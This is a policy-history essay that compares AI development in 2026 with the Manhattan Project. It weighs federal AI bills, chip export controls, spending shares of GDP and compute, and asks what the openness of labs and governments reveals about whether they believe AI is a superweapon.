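| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Representative Don Beyer | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and officials could limit how fast models improve |
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | It is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards |

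Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the administration's current practice into law. The SAFE AI Act would come closest to wartime control, because officials could influence a model's development as well as its release. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, which is a long time in this field. The Manhattan Project produced a working bomb less than three years after Groves was appointed to lead it.

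Any of these bills would need the president's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". This is hard to reconcile with his administration's actions, since it had taken two models off the market and was approving customers for others. One explanation is that Trump objects to fixed rules but not to officials intervening when they see a reason to. The administration's conduct suggests that it takes the danger of some models more seriously than the president's remarks imply.

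### Chips and uranium ore

Advanced AI chips are the nearest thing AI has to uranium ore, because a country that lacks them will struggle to train the best models. The United States bought up ore to keep it from everyone else, but it leaves chips in private hands and uses export licences to decide which foreigners can have them. In May 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licences too. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that they may have been able to buy chips without one for 18 months, although some Trump officials denied that there had been a gap. On 19 November another rule restricted the renting of chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies now need a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power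 to Chinese-owned firms. The rule also requires licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, to stop chips from being passed on to China. Data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off their Chinese customers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). It also cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have already reached China. The government has not tried to keep every advanced chip from China, and in June Ball mocked the administration for wanting to sell such chips to China while keeping Anthropic's models from the British. The United States therefore controls chips much less tightly than it controlled ore in 1945. But chip controls could matter for longer if they were enforced well, because chips become outdated within a few years and a rival has to keep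 getting new ones.

### Which items on the checklist are met?

| Wartime control | Closest match for AI in December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The government owned the plants and their product | Private companies own the laboratories and the model weights | Absent |
| It told contractors what to make and when | It asks laboratories to delay or limit releases, and reportedly to pause some research | Partly met |
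| It decided who could work | Companies choose their own staff, apart from the 18-day ban on foreigners' access to two models | Absent as a regular practice |
| With Britain, it controlled most high-grade ore | It licenses exports of advanced chips | Partly met |

Ownership is the clearest difference. A 2026 funding round valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and private investors expect to profit from what it builds. The ban on foreigners came closest to a wartime clearance rule, but it excluded people by nationality without assessing whether each person was a risk. Marcus predicted that it would drive Chinese-born researchers back to China, even though the policy was meant to keep American AI out of foreign hands.

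The government's strongest power over AI is its influence on releases, which has no close wartime counterpart because no company owned a bomb it could sell. The NSA examines a model only after it is finished, when the weights are already on a company's servers and a spy could steal them. The June order also doesn't limit what a laboratory does with an unreleased model, including using it to develop a better one.

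## What share of national resources did the bomb take, and what does AI take?

At its peak, the Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of American GDP and 1% of federal spending. In 2026 private companies are spending two to five times that share of GDP on AI, depending on what one counts. The federal government's visible spending on AI is roughly a twenty-fifth of the bomb's share of the budget. Companies expect to earn their money back, so their spending is weak evidence that they think they are building a superweapon. Government spending must be judged separately, because private investors are already paying for most of the work.

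### From $6,000 to $1.8 billion

In November 1939, the uranium committee recommended buying 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide. According to the Smyth Report, the Army and Navy had transferred $6,000 for materials by February 1940. A year after the recommendation, physicists had spent only about $3,200 of it, on graphite and cadmium.

The first large contract, in November 1940, gave Columbia University $40,000 for a year's work, including both measurements and materials. In June, a group of advisers that included Fermi and Szilard had recommended about $40,000 for measurements and another $100,000 for uranium and graphite, enough to build between a fifth and a quarter of the smallest reactor they thought would work.

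| Date | Money for fission |
|---|---|
| February 1940 | $6,000 for materials |
| November 1940 | $40,000 contract with Columbia |
| July 1941 | A further $267,000 approved |
| November 1941 | 16 approved projects, worth about $300,000 in all |
| Total to late 1942 | About $15 million |
| Late 1942 to August 1945 | About $1.8 billion |

By November 1941, the defence research body that oversaw the uranium work had approved several million dollars for radar development at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Radiation Laboratory, at least ten times as much as fission had received. Radar was already detecting enemy aircraft, while nobody knew whether a bomb would be ready before the war ended. Wartime officials have good reason to pay first for what is likely to work soon, even if something else might be far more powerful.

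Nearly all of the $15 million must date from after November 1941. By then, British results and a review by the National Academy of Sciences had persuaded Vannevar Bush to push the uranium work harder.

The government originally planned to spend far less than 0.4% of GDP. The first estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. That was well under a tenth of 1% of one year's GDP. The final cost was about 15 times as high, though it covered two more years. The peak share therefore partly reflects how hard it was to separate uranium and how willing the government was to keep paying as the cost grew.

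### What the project cost at its height

Ord puts the total cost at $1.83 billion, and the Congressional Research Service puts it at $2.2 billion. Both draw on the same official history, but Ord's total ends in August 1945. The government kept assembling weapons after Japan surrendered, and the higher figure includes spending through 1946. Ord also adds $76 million that the air force spent on refitting bombers and training crews, which was outside the Manhattan Project's own budget.

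The two sources also give different peak years. Ord's monthly totals show that 51% of spending fell in 1944, while the Congressional Research Service puts peak funding in 1946. Funding and spending can differ in a given year because an agency can receive money before it spends it.

1944 is the better year for measuring the burden on the country. The Congressional Research Service's percentages support this choice, because 1% of federal outlays equals 0.4% of GDP only when total outlays are about 40% of GDP. Outlays were near that level in 1944 and 1945 but had fallen to about a quarter of GDP by 1946.

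Ord writes in one place that the programme used about "a two-thousandth of GDP" at its peak, or 0.05%. This is probably a slip. Elsewhere he estimates the whole programme at 0.75% of one year's GDP, and the 51% of that spent at the peak comes to 0.38%, so the correct fraction is about one part in 260.

This was a modest sum by wartime standards. The whole programme cost about as much as nine days of the war, and the United States spent nearly three times as much on clothing for its forces. Spending the same share of GDP on one technology would be more conspicuous for a peacetime government, because it would not already be spending 40% of GDP on war.

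Building facilities took about two-thirds of the money, and operating them took one-third. Scientific work, including Los Alamos, took only about 8%. Ord warns that such figures understate how much the project depended on scientists, who were cheap to employ but very hard to find. He obtained an estimate from the Atomic Heritage Foundation that between 6,000 and 10,000 of them took part.

The project employed a little over 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944, not counting several thousand military staff. This was almost one in a thousand Americans and about one in five hundred workers. Conditions were bad and many people left, so around 500,000 worked on the project at some point.

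### What the same shares would be in 2026

Converting the wartime shares into current dollars requires current GDP and federal spending. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *U.S. Ran a $2 Trillion Deficit Last Year, We Estimate* (2026) puts publicly held federal debt at $32.3 trillion, or 100% of GDP, so GDP is also about $32.3 trillion. Reuters' *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026) gives federal outlays of $7.40 trillion for the year that ended in September.

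- 0.4% of GDP: 0.004 × $32.3 trillion = about $129 billion a year
- 1% of federal outlays: 0.01 × $7.40 trillion = $74 billion a year

Comparing shares of GDP and shares of federal outlays gives different answers because the federal government now spends about 23% of GDP, compared with more than 40% in 1944. GDP is the better basis for measuring how much of the economy AI takes, and outlays for judging how much of its budget the government is willing to commit. The whole wartime programme cost 0.75% of one year's GDP, which would be about $242 billion today. Employing the same share of today's population would require roughly 310,000 workers.

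Adjusting only for inflation gives a much smaller number. Ord puts the programme's total cost at about $30 billion in 2016 dollars, which several technology companies could now spend in a few months. That figure understates how seriously the government took the bomb, because the American economy was far smaller in 1944, so $1.83 billion was a much larger share of it.

### What companies are spending on AI

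Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to make $720 billion to $740 billion in capital investments in 2026, according to forecasts compiled in October by Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*. Amazon forecast $220 billion, Google $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter alone, about 1.6 times what a full year at the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would come to today.

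These totals are only a rough measure of American investment in AI. They include data centres abroad and spending that has little to do with AI. About a third of Amazon's third-quarter total, for example, went to parts of the company other than AWS, its cloud computing business. The totals also omit every other company that is building data centres.

The research firm TS Lombard has estimated the national total directly. *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says* (Roeloffs, 2026) reports that the firm expected the United States to account for more than 80% of the $800 billion spent worldwide on AI and data centres in 2026. That is at least $640 billion, or about 2% of GDP, which is five times the Manhattan Project's peak share. Other forecasters put the AI share at up to 2.5%.

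*The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) uses a stricter measure and gives a lower estimate for AI infrastructure, about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. The estimate, published by the research group Epoch AI, counts only investment inside the United States. It adds spending on data centre construction and networking equipment to companies' spending on computers above the 2015 to 2022 trend. Subtracting the trend excludes ordinary office computers, but it could also exclude some AI spending if companies have cut back on other equipment. Spending has risen quickly since that quarter, so the figure for the full year will probably be higher.

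Even 0.8% of the economy is twice the Manhattan Project's wartime peak, so AI passes the benchmark for economic share whichever measure is used. It does not meet the other half of the test, because the state does not decide what the money is for.

### Why companies would spend this much anyway

The companies are making a real sacrifice. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell by 70% in a year to about $62 billion. It was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta in the third quarter. Google has also committed to $924 billion of future purchases. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that capital spending by these four and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

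Such sacrifices are good evidence that the companies expect AI to be very valuable. But they explain that value to investors in commercial terms. Amazon believes AWS can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and reach $1 trillion in annual revenue within five to ten years. Meta expects Muse, its AI system, to become "highly profitable" if its running costs keep falling quickly. Fitzgerald counts mentions of superintelligence each quarter and found none by Amazon or Google.

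That count proves little by itself, since executives who privately expected a superweapon would still talk to shareholders about revenue. It does show that they can justify the investment without mentioning a superweapon. A company could also expect both revenue and a superweapon, and its data centres would look the same either way. Heavy spending on a model that the company never meant to sell would be better evidence that it saw AI as a superweapon.

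The government was the bomb's only customer, so the bomb offered no profit comparable to AI's, and no company would have built Oak Ridge as an investment. The wartime spending is therefore easier to interpret than investment in AI, because officials had little reason to spend the money unless they thought a weapon might result.

Private investors have also spent larger shares of GDP on technologies that were not weapons. Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, compares AI with the American railway boom of the 1870s, which drew private capital worth 2% to 3% of GDP. Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, puts the telecommunications boom at 1.2% of GDP in 2000 and housing at 6.6% in 2005. All three booms ended badly. Slok also reports that forecasters expect the largest cloud companies alone to invest about 3% of GDP a year from 2027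 to 2029. That would put AI ahead of the railways as a share of GDP, but it would not make AI a weapon.

### The Apollo programme

Public spending can also reach the Manhattan Project's share of GDP without buying a weapon. The Apollo Moon programme matched that share, 0.4%, at its peak in 1966, when it also took 2.2% of federal outlays, more than twice the bomb's share. The Congressional Research Service puts Apollo's total cost at $98 billion in 2008 dollars, compared with $22 billion for the bomb, though Apollo's spending ran over 14 fiscal years instead of five.

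The United States undertook Apollo in response to a threat. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite and the first person into space, and many Americans feared losing control of space to a rival. Yet the goal was a Moon landing, and the government let the world watch. A government that spends as much as Apollo cost probably thinks it is in an important race, but the amount doesn't show whether it expects a superweapon, scientific knowledge or prestige.

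Grand language is an even weaker sign of a government's priorities than spending. President Jimmy Carter called the energy crisis of the 1970s "the moral equivalent of war", but federal spending on energy technology research peaked in 1980 at about 0.1% of GDP and 0.5% of federal outlays. That was about a quarter of the Manhattan Project's share of GDP and half its share of outlays.

| Spending | Share of GDP | Who paid |
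|---|---|---|
| Federal energy research, 1980 | 0.1% | Government |
| Manhattan Project, 1944 | 0.4% | Government |
| Apollo programme, 1966 | 0.4% | Government |
| AI infrastructure in the United States, early 2026 (Juniewicz) | 0.8% | Mostly companies |
| Telecommunications boom, 2000 | 1.2% | Mostly companies |
| AI and data centres, 2026 (TS Lombard) | About 2% | Mostly companies |
| Railway boom, 1870s | 2% to 3% | Private investors |

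### What the federal government spends on AI

The federal government's visible spending on AI is a far smaller share of its outlays than spending on the bomb was. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) examined 1,743 new federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions mentioned AI. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion under them, or roughly $2.9 billion a year. That is about 0.04% of one year's federal outlays, compared with 1% for the bomb.

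The contracts could be worth up to $91.8 billion, but much of that total is in agreements under which an agency orders work later and negotiates the price of each order. If agencies spent the full amount evenly over five years, they would spend about $18 billion a year, a quarter of the $74 billion benchmark.

The Defense Department accounts for 98.9% of the potential value. This shows strong military interest in AI, but the department would want AI for logistics and paperwork even if it expected no decisive weapon. Denford and colleagues think the government is still experimenting, partly because so many suppliers have only one or two contracts. By contrast, about 80% of the Manhattan Project's money went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, two sites that existed to make material for a bomb.

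The previous set of contracts, from January 2022 to September 2023, committed $675 million. The new total is more than ten times as large, though it covers a longer period. Funding for fission grew even faster between 1941 and 1943, after officials had decided that a bomb was feasible.

The contract search probably misses a lot of spending. It leaves out research grants and perhaps most of the Genesis Mission's work in national laboratories. It would also miss a secret programme whose descriptions did not mention AI, just as a similar search in 1944 would have missed the Manhattan Project. Still, the missing spending would have to be about 25 times the amount found to reach the benchmark.

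The government can also benefit from AI without paying to develop it. Companies have already built the models and data centres, so officials who thought AI was a superweapon might decide to control or borrow them instead of paying to build more. The low figure is therefore good evidence that the government is not running its own Manhattan Project, but weaker evidence about how powerful officials expect AI to become.

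### What a government-led project could buy

Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 how many arithmetic operations the United States could use to train a single model if it put its money and chips into one project. At 0.4% of GDP, the Manhattan Project's peak share, the AI project would have about $122 billion a year. Their main calculation used $244 billion, or 0.8% of GDP, which they took as NASA's share at the height of Apollo. The Congressional Research Service's figures imply a share closer to 0.6% for Apollo alone, which received about two-thirds of NASA's funding in 1966.

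Their calculation assumes three years of spending, with 80% of the money going on hardware:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

The terms in brackets add up the three years' purchases, with chips improving by 30% a year. The next figures are the yearly budget and the operations per second that a dollar bought with an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The training run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and uses 40% of the chips' capacity. The final factor of 2 accounts for less precise arithmetic, which runs twice as fast. With the Manhattan Project's share of GDP instead of NASA's, the answer would be half as large, about 6 × 10²⁸ operations.

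For a second estimate, Berg and Ho projected Nvidia's sales and assumed that the project gathered most of the country's AI chips. This gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s and about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. From the two estimates, they concluded that a national project could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. That run would be about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's and roughly two years ahead of the existing trend.

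The chips would need about 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought the government could supply this by giving the project first claim on new gas-fired power stations. A site that used so much power would be hard to hide, even if Congress agreed to hide the budget.

Private spending has since overtaken Berg and Ho's estimate of $244 billion a year. The four companies plan to spend about three times as much in 2026, although some of that money will pay for other things or go abroad. The government could therefore contribute more by pooling computers than by adding money. Berg and Ho calculated that combining the country's computing resources would provide four or five times what the largest project had, enough to move progress forward by about a year. They also warned that very large training runs need smaller trial runs first, which take time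 however much money is available.

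## Does falling short of the benchmark show disbelief?

Falling short of the fission benchmark is only weak evidence that a laboratory or government does not believe AI will be a superweapon, because believers also have reasons to publish, sell their products and put off making laws. In early 1940 most American institutions treated fission as ordinary science, although a few of their physicists already feared a bomb.

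The question arises because many people in AI talk as though they are building something extremely dangerous. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) notes that leading machine-learning scientists signed a letter ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested a regulator like the one that oversees American nuclear power plants. But a researcher can fear extinction from losing control of AI without expecting a superweapon that would win a war for whoever builds it first. Such a researcher would want safety findings to spread widely, so publishing them does not show complacency.

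### How much should openness change an observer's mind?

Conduct is evidence of belief only so far as believers and disbelievers would act differently. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a particular laboratory believes it is building a superweapon. The observer also expects 40% of believing laboratories to work openly, compared with 90% of disbelieving ones. These figures are only an illustration. Of 1,000 such laboratories, 300 would believe and 120 of those would work openly, while 700 would disbelieve and 630 of those would work openly. If the laboratory does work openly, the chance that it believes is therefore

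120 / (120 + 630) = 16%

Openness has roughly halved the observer's estimate. But this depends on the assumption that most believers would be secretive, and the fission record supports that assumption mainly for countries at war or close to it. If 80% of believers would also work openly in peacetime, the chance becomes

240 / (240 + 630) = about 28%

The observer has now learned almost nothing. Much of the disagreement about what AI laboratories' conduct reveals comes from different estimates of how often someone who believes AI is a superweapon would work openly under present conditions.

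Secrecy can be stronger evidence than openness. On the original figures, 180 believers and 70 disbelievers would be secretive, so secrecy would raise the estimate from 30% to 72%. But secrecy is strong evidence only when disbelievers have little reason to practise it. Nearly every company guards its trade secrets, so a hidden training method should barely change the estimate.

The benchmark's four indicators are not independent. Peace makes a secrecy law, a state project and strict clearances all less likely, so an observer who treats each shortfall as separate evidence counts the effect of peace several times. Treating all four shortfalls as independent would reduce the estimate to below 2% on the original figures and to 21% on the peacetime figures.

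Belief also comes in degrees. Fermi wanted to publish despite a 10% chance of a chain reaction. This showed how he weighed a small risk, but an observer could easily have concluded that he believed there was no danger.

### The benchmark applied to its own period

An observer who applied the benchmark to the United States in February 1940 would have found almost none of the signs it looks for, and would naturally have concluded that Americans did not believe in an atomic bomb. Weart writes that publication in neutral countries was "scarcely impeded" after war broke out in Europe. No statute made uranium research secret, and the government had provided only a few thousand dollars for materials.

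This would have been roughly right about the government and most physicists, but wrong about Szilard and his friends, who had tried to organise secrecy a year earlier. That same month, Szilard sent the *Physical Review* his reactor paper and asked the journal not to print it. An outsider could not have counted this as evidence, because the public could not see that a paper had been withheld. The benchmark would also have been a poor guide to the government's later actions, since the government launched a full-scale bomb effort less than two years later.

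Scientists' statements would not have helped much either, because they had been discussing atomic explosions for decades. Badash and colleagues found that in 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy called the earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that might need only a detonator. In 1922 the physicist Francis Aston considered whether a runaway reaction could turn the planet into a new star, and judged the chance too remote to take seriously. Yet when Szilard proposed secrecy in 1935, leading British physicists still found the idea alien. People can talk sincerely about a danger for years without changing how they work, especially if nobody knows how to cause it.

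For Germany, the benchmark would have been wrong in the other direction. Ord describes a secret meeting on fission in April 1939, followed immediately by a secret project in the war office. German scientists also stopped publishing on the subject after war began in September. An observer at the end of 1939 would have judged Germany much more committed to a bomb than the United States was. But by June 1942 German leaders had decided against a large bomb programme.

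The war explains much of this error. Weart notes that scientists in Germany, France and Britain withheld work on any subject remotely of military interest, so a German physicist who thought the bomb was a fantasy would probably have kept quiet too. If 95% of believers and 80% of disbelievers are secretive in wartime, learning that someone is secretive raises the estimated chance that they believe from 30% to only 34%.

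The Soviet Union later ran a serious bomb programme with rather loose secrecy. Ord recounts that the physicist Anatoli Alexandrov got lost on his first visit to its Moscow laboratory and asked some children for directions. One of them told him it was over the fence, where they were making the atomic bomb. Ord suggests that the Soviets worried less about spies because they were behind their rivals. China may be less worried today for the same reason, so Chinese companies' releases of model weights are only weak evidence that China's leaders doubt AI's military importance.

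### AI as a general-purpose technology

The simplest explanation for the shortfall is that most people who build or govern AI do not expect it to be a superweapon. They may have concluded, after careful thought, that AI is a general-purpose technology. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives good reasons for this view. Most uses of AI are likely to be commercial, and armed forces will often use it for tasks such as supporting decisions. Nuclear weapons need plutonium or enriched uranium, but AI has no ingredient as easy to control. Advanced chips come closest, yet smugglers have reportedly taken many to China, and better algorithms can reduce the need for them. Even one crude nuclear weapon changes how other countries treat its owner, whereas the value of AI rises gradually as it improves.

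Anyone who accepts this has good reason to publish and sell. Secrecy would sacrifice profits and delay useful applications without keeping the technology from rivals for long. AI could still have a large military effect. In its paper on international security, OpenAI gives the example of the marine chronometer, a clock that let sailors work out their longitude. It was a tool for commercial shipping, but it also transformed naval warfare, and countries that had been safe from European navies soon became vulnerable to them.

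The main weakness of this explanation is that it fits current AI better than the future systems people worry about. AI Frontiers accepts that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, but calls the idea ambiguous and unproven. People who expect superintelligence to be a superweapon could agree with nearly everything the article says about the AI of 2025. The explanation also fits some events of 2026 poorly, because a government that saw AI only as another useful technology would have had less reason to force a company to withdraw its best models.

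Official language does little to settle the question. The contents of the Genesis Mission order suggest that officials wanted faster science, and they are better evidence than the president's comparison of the mission to the Manhattan Project. CAFE found it telling that he chose a programme that built a bomb rather than the Apollo programme or the Human Genome Project.

### Belief that has not yet changed conduct

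Officials may believe that AI is a superweapon but not yet have acted on that belief. Aschenbrenner made the boldest forecast that they will act in *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading laboratories to agree to merge, more or less voluntarily, and thought they might work with the Defense Department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

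Aschenbrenner expected the government to act late and then very quickly, as it did in the Covid pandemic. In late February 2020 New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks, the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than 10% of GDP. He saw the same pattern in the atomic programme, which Szilard thought official sluggishness had delayed by at least a year. For AI, he thought the turning point might be a model that helped novices make biological weapons, a model that hacked critical systems by itself, or the discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated the laboratories.

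By December 2026 some of this had happened. Officials' alarm over Mythos Preview led to an order on testing such models, and laboratories have since delayed releases at the government's request, which resembles the semi-voluntary cooperation that Aschenbrenner predicted. But with two years of his forecast still to run, the leading laboratories have not merged, there is no public sign that their researchers have moved to a guarded site, and Congress has not approved trillions of dollars for a project.

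Critics reply that such a project is not inevitable, since governments seldom take over an industry just because armies depend on it. Tanks and missiles could not exist without electricity, yet private companies did much of the work of developing and spreading it. A B-2 bomber needs jet engines, but the government can protect the bomber's design without taking over every company that makes engines. It could treat AI similarly, buying models from companies and keeping secret only the data and tools it adds for military use.

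This reply is convincing if a model needs a lot of extra work before it is useful in war. It is less convincing if a model can break into an enemy's networks with little preparation, because a spy who stole the weights would then have most of the weapon. Aschenbrenner also thinks no private company could protect its weights from a determined Chinese effort without the government's help. If he is right, the government might take over security and leave the rest of the business in private hands.

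The comparison with 1940 is also weaker for laboratories than for the government. The scientists most worried about fission made sacrifices first, and the government followed. Some of the people who give the strongest warnings about AI run the companies that sell the models, and they have had years to act. These executives cannot reasonably say that it is too early to have done much, as a legislator who heard of superintelligence last year could.

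### Belief that cannot easily be acted on

A company or government may believe AI is a superweapon but lack the money or power to act on that belief. A company that stopped selling its best models would lose money it needs for chips, and its customers would go to a rival. Most of the physicists who withheld papers in 1940 risked their reputations but had no investors to repay. The government cannot classify private AI research without a new law, which courts might strike down.

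The largest obstacle to inferring disbelief may be that AI is being developed in peacetime. Weart attributes the physicists' self-censorship to the "extraordinary coincidence" that history's most dangerous scientific secret appeared just as its greatest war began. If he is right, the fission benchmark reflects the combined effect of belief and a world war, and belief alone should produce much less secrecy.

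Some believers also oppose secrecy on principle. Ord writes that Bohr thought science had to be completely open and rise above national disputes, and that he saw secrecy as a grave threat to this. According to Weart, even Szilard and Teller later argued strongly for the advantages of open publication. A modern believer might think that openness makes an arms race less likely. Another might think the race has already begun, and sell as many products as possible to pay for winning it.

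An opinion article in the South China Morning Post suggests that the American state has become too weak to repeat what it did in the 1940s. It calls the government a "mere tenant" under the Genesis Mission and says it was once a "sovereign owner". This is a fair description of who owns the laboratories, but it understates the government's power. In June 2026, one letter from the Commerce Department was enough to take a leading company's newest models offline.

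Circumstances don't fully explain the shortfall, because some precautions are inexpensive and legal. A laboratory can limit which employees see its training methods, or stop advertising what its unreleased models can do, without a war or a new statute. If cost were all that held believers back, they would already have taken nearly all of these precautions. Laboratories have taken some, but Aschenbrenner and others were still finding obvious gaps in 2024 and 2025.

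A company that is afraid only of losing to its competitors should welcome a rule that binds every company. Anthropic has said it wants the government to have legal power to block unsafe releases, which fits this explanation. It would be harder to excuse a company that claimed to fear a superweapon while lobbying against every such rule.

### Secrecy that outsiders cannot see

Some of the shortfall may be only apparent, because outsiders cannot see what laboratories and governments are doing. To them, a well-kept secret like the Manhattan Project can look much like having nothing to hide. The United States does keep some of its current actions secret, including the rules officials follow when they review unreleased models.

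But a project large enough to meet the benchmark would be hard to hide. It would need huge numbers of chips, a lot of electricity and many well-known researchers. Competitors would notice if those researchers stopped publishing and stopped changing jobs, just as a Soviet physicist reportedly noticed that scientists' names had vanished from the journals. A single finding or an unreleased model is much easier to hide. So secrecy could explain much of the apparent shortfall in withheld findings, but very little of the shortfall in state ownership.

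The explanation also becomes impossible to refute if its supporters treat a lack of evidence as proof of good secrecy. They need to specify what traces a hidden programme would leave and how long it could go unnoticed.

### Is fission the wrong standard?

Gibbons argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, partly because AI would cause harm differently. An American president can order a nuclear launch that kills millions of people within half an hour. When the head of an AI company releases a model, any harm comes later, from other people using it maliciously on a large scale. She quotes two experts who argue in Foreign Affairs that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve.

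If they are right, secrecy like that of 1940 may be the wrong thing to look for. Nobody could have made the atomic bomb safer by giving the public a limited version first. But an AI laboratory can give a model to people who defend computer systems before selling it more widely, and it can block dangerous requests. A company that took these steps carefully might be acting on a strong belief in the danger while falling well short of the fission benchmark.

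Gibbons accepts the nuclear comparison in part, as a useful warning about giving one person enormous responsibility, whether a president with sole authority to launch missiles or a chief executive who decides when to release a model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz also holds that an analogy can inform policy even where the technologies differ.

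Using fission as a benchmark requires even less similarity, because it compares how people behave when they expect a decisive weapon, and two very different technologies could create that expectation. But the criticism should affect which conduct counts as evidence. It is still fair to ask how well a laboratory protects its algorithmic secrets and weights. Selling a public chatbot is much weaker evidence of disbelief, because the bomb had no equivalent product.

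### Different beliefs inside one institution

Describing what a government or laboratory believes as if everyone in it agreed is misleading. At Columbia, Pegram ruled for publication in 1939 and against it in 1940. An observer who treated Columbia as a single actor would have thought its view had changed, although Szilard had wanted secrecy all along.

People in the same institution may also have different information. Ord recounts that after Briggs filed away the British report in 1941, Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist on the British project, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had responded. He told Ernest Lawrence about the British results, and the two pressed the case in Washington. The American government had had the evidence for months, but it changed course only after the evidence reached people willing to act on it.

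AI creates similar gaps in knowledge. NSA staff who test unreleased models may know about abilities that most members of Congress have never heard of. Rules that keep laboratory staff from seeing one another's work can have the same effect, so a researcher on a secret project may expect a superweapon while a colleague thinks the company makes office software.

People's jobs and interests also influence what they say and do. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that some people who promote the idea of a race with China sincerely believe it, while others want government contracts, looser regulation or returns on their investments. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, described an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Officials may therefore talk about a race because it helps them get budgets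 approved, whether or not they believe in it.

Institutions often act on compromises that match nobody's beliefs. The length of the review period in the June 2026 executive order, for example, reflects bargaining with companies more than anyone's view of how dangerous the models were.

### Belief is not truth

Even clear evidence that people believed in an AI superweapon would not show that they were right. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb. But Germany had set aside its bomb effort by June 1942, three months before Groves took charge of the American one. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) argues that better intelligence about Germany that year could have reduced the need for the Manhattan Project, freeing resources for other war production and delaying the arrival of nuclear weapons. Ord finds it surprising that the United States and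 Britain did so little spying on the German programme, since fear of it was a key reason for starting their own.

The Americans correctly believed that a bomb was possible, but they also believed, mistakenly, that Germany was close to building one. Both beliefs led them to spend heavily and keep secrets, so their conduct couldn't have shown which belief was true. The United States made a similar mistake in the late 1950s, when intelligence officials predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. American leaders hurried to build more of their own, but a new estimate in 1961 put the number of Soviet missiles at four.

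People who favour a race to superintelligence usually believe both that it could be a superweapon and that China is trying to build it first. Transformer argues that the idea of a race may rest on basic misunderstandings of China's priorities. If so, American secrecy and spending could grow rapidly in response to a race that China was not in, even if superintelligence proved as powerful as its supporters expect.

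Disbelief can be mistaken too. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, dismissed talk of using atomic energy with the means then available as "moonshine". Six years later, Bohr thought fission was very unlikely to produce a devastating explosion. If AI companies privately doubted they were building a superweapon, their doubts would be worth taking seriously because they know the technology well, but Rutherford and Bohr also knew their field well.

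### What would help to separate the explanations?

Each explanation leads to different expectations about what laboratories and governments will do next.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| They see a general-purpose technology | Laboratories keep selling stronger models even when holding them back would cost little | A company permanently keeps a valuable model off the market because of its military power |
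| Belief is too recent to have changed much | Secrecy, public money and state control all grow soon after an alarming demonstration | Several alarming demonstrations pass and little has changed by the end of 2028 |
| Circumstances block action | Companies take every cheap precaution and support rules that also bind their rivals | An obstacle disappears and their conduct stays the same |
| The secrecy is hidden | Researchers drop out of public view, or large purchases of chips have no known purpose | Records released later show no large hidden programme |
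| Fission is the wrong standard | Companies accept large costs for safeguards and staged releases, but care little about secrecy | They neglect these precautions as well |

The most informative evidence would come from a change that removed one obstacle and left the others in place. For example, Congress could require every American frontier laboratory to meet the same strict security standard before releasing a model. A laboratory could then no longer blame its own weak security on American competitors. If it supported the rule and improved quickly, competition had probably been holding it back. If it fought the rule or did the bare minimum, disbelief would become more likely, although the laboratory might still be worried about foreign rivals.

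The response to Mythos Preview partly tests whether officials act once they see a danger. They acted within months, which supports the view that alarming demonstrations can change behavior quickly. An order that covered not just hacking but also models that can design weapons or improve their own successors would be better evidence of whether officials expect a superweapon.

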